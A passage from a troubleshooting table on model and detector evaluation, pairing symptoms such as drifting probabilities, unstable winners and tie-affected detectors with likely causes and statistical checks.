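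| Probabilities that drift | The team selected on ranking, which ignores calibration, or the base rate or underlying model has changed | Compare average scores with the share of bad items in fresh labelled samples. If correcting for the new base rate closes the gap, the base rate was the cause |
| A winner that changes with each resample | The differences are smaller than the measurement error, or a few items decide the metric | Repeat the selection on resampled items and count how often each version wins |
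| A winner that does worse at approval than at selection | Repeated selection inflated its score | Run the runners-up on the approval data too. If they fall just as far, the new data are harder; if the winner falls much further, its lead was partly luck |
| A detector with whole-number scores that looks weak under a strict limit | Ties left part of its alarm budget unused | Compare the detectors at the same measured false-alarm rate |
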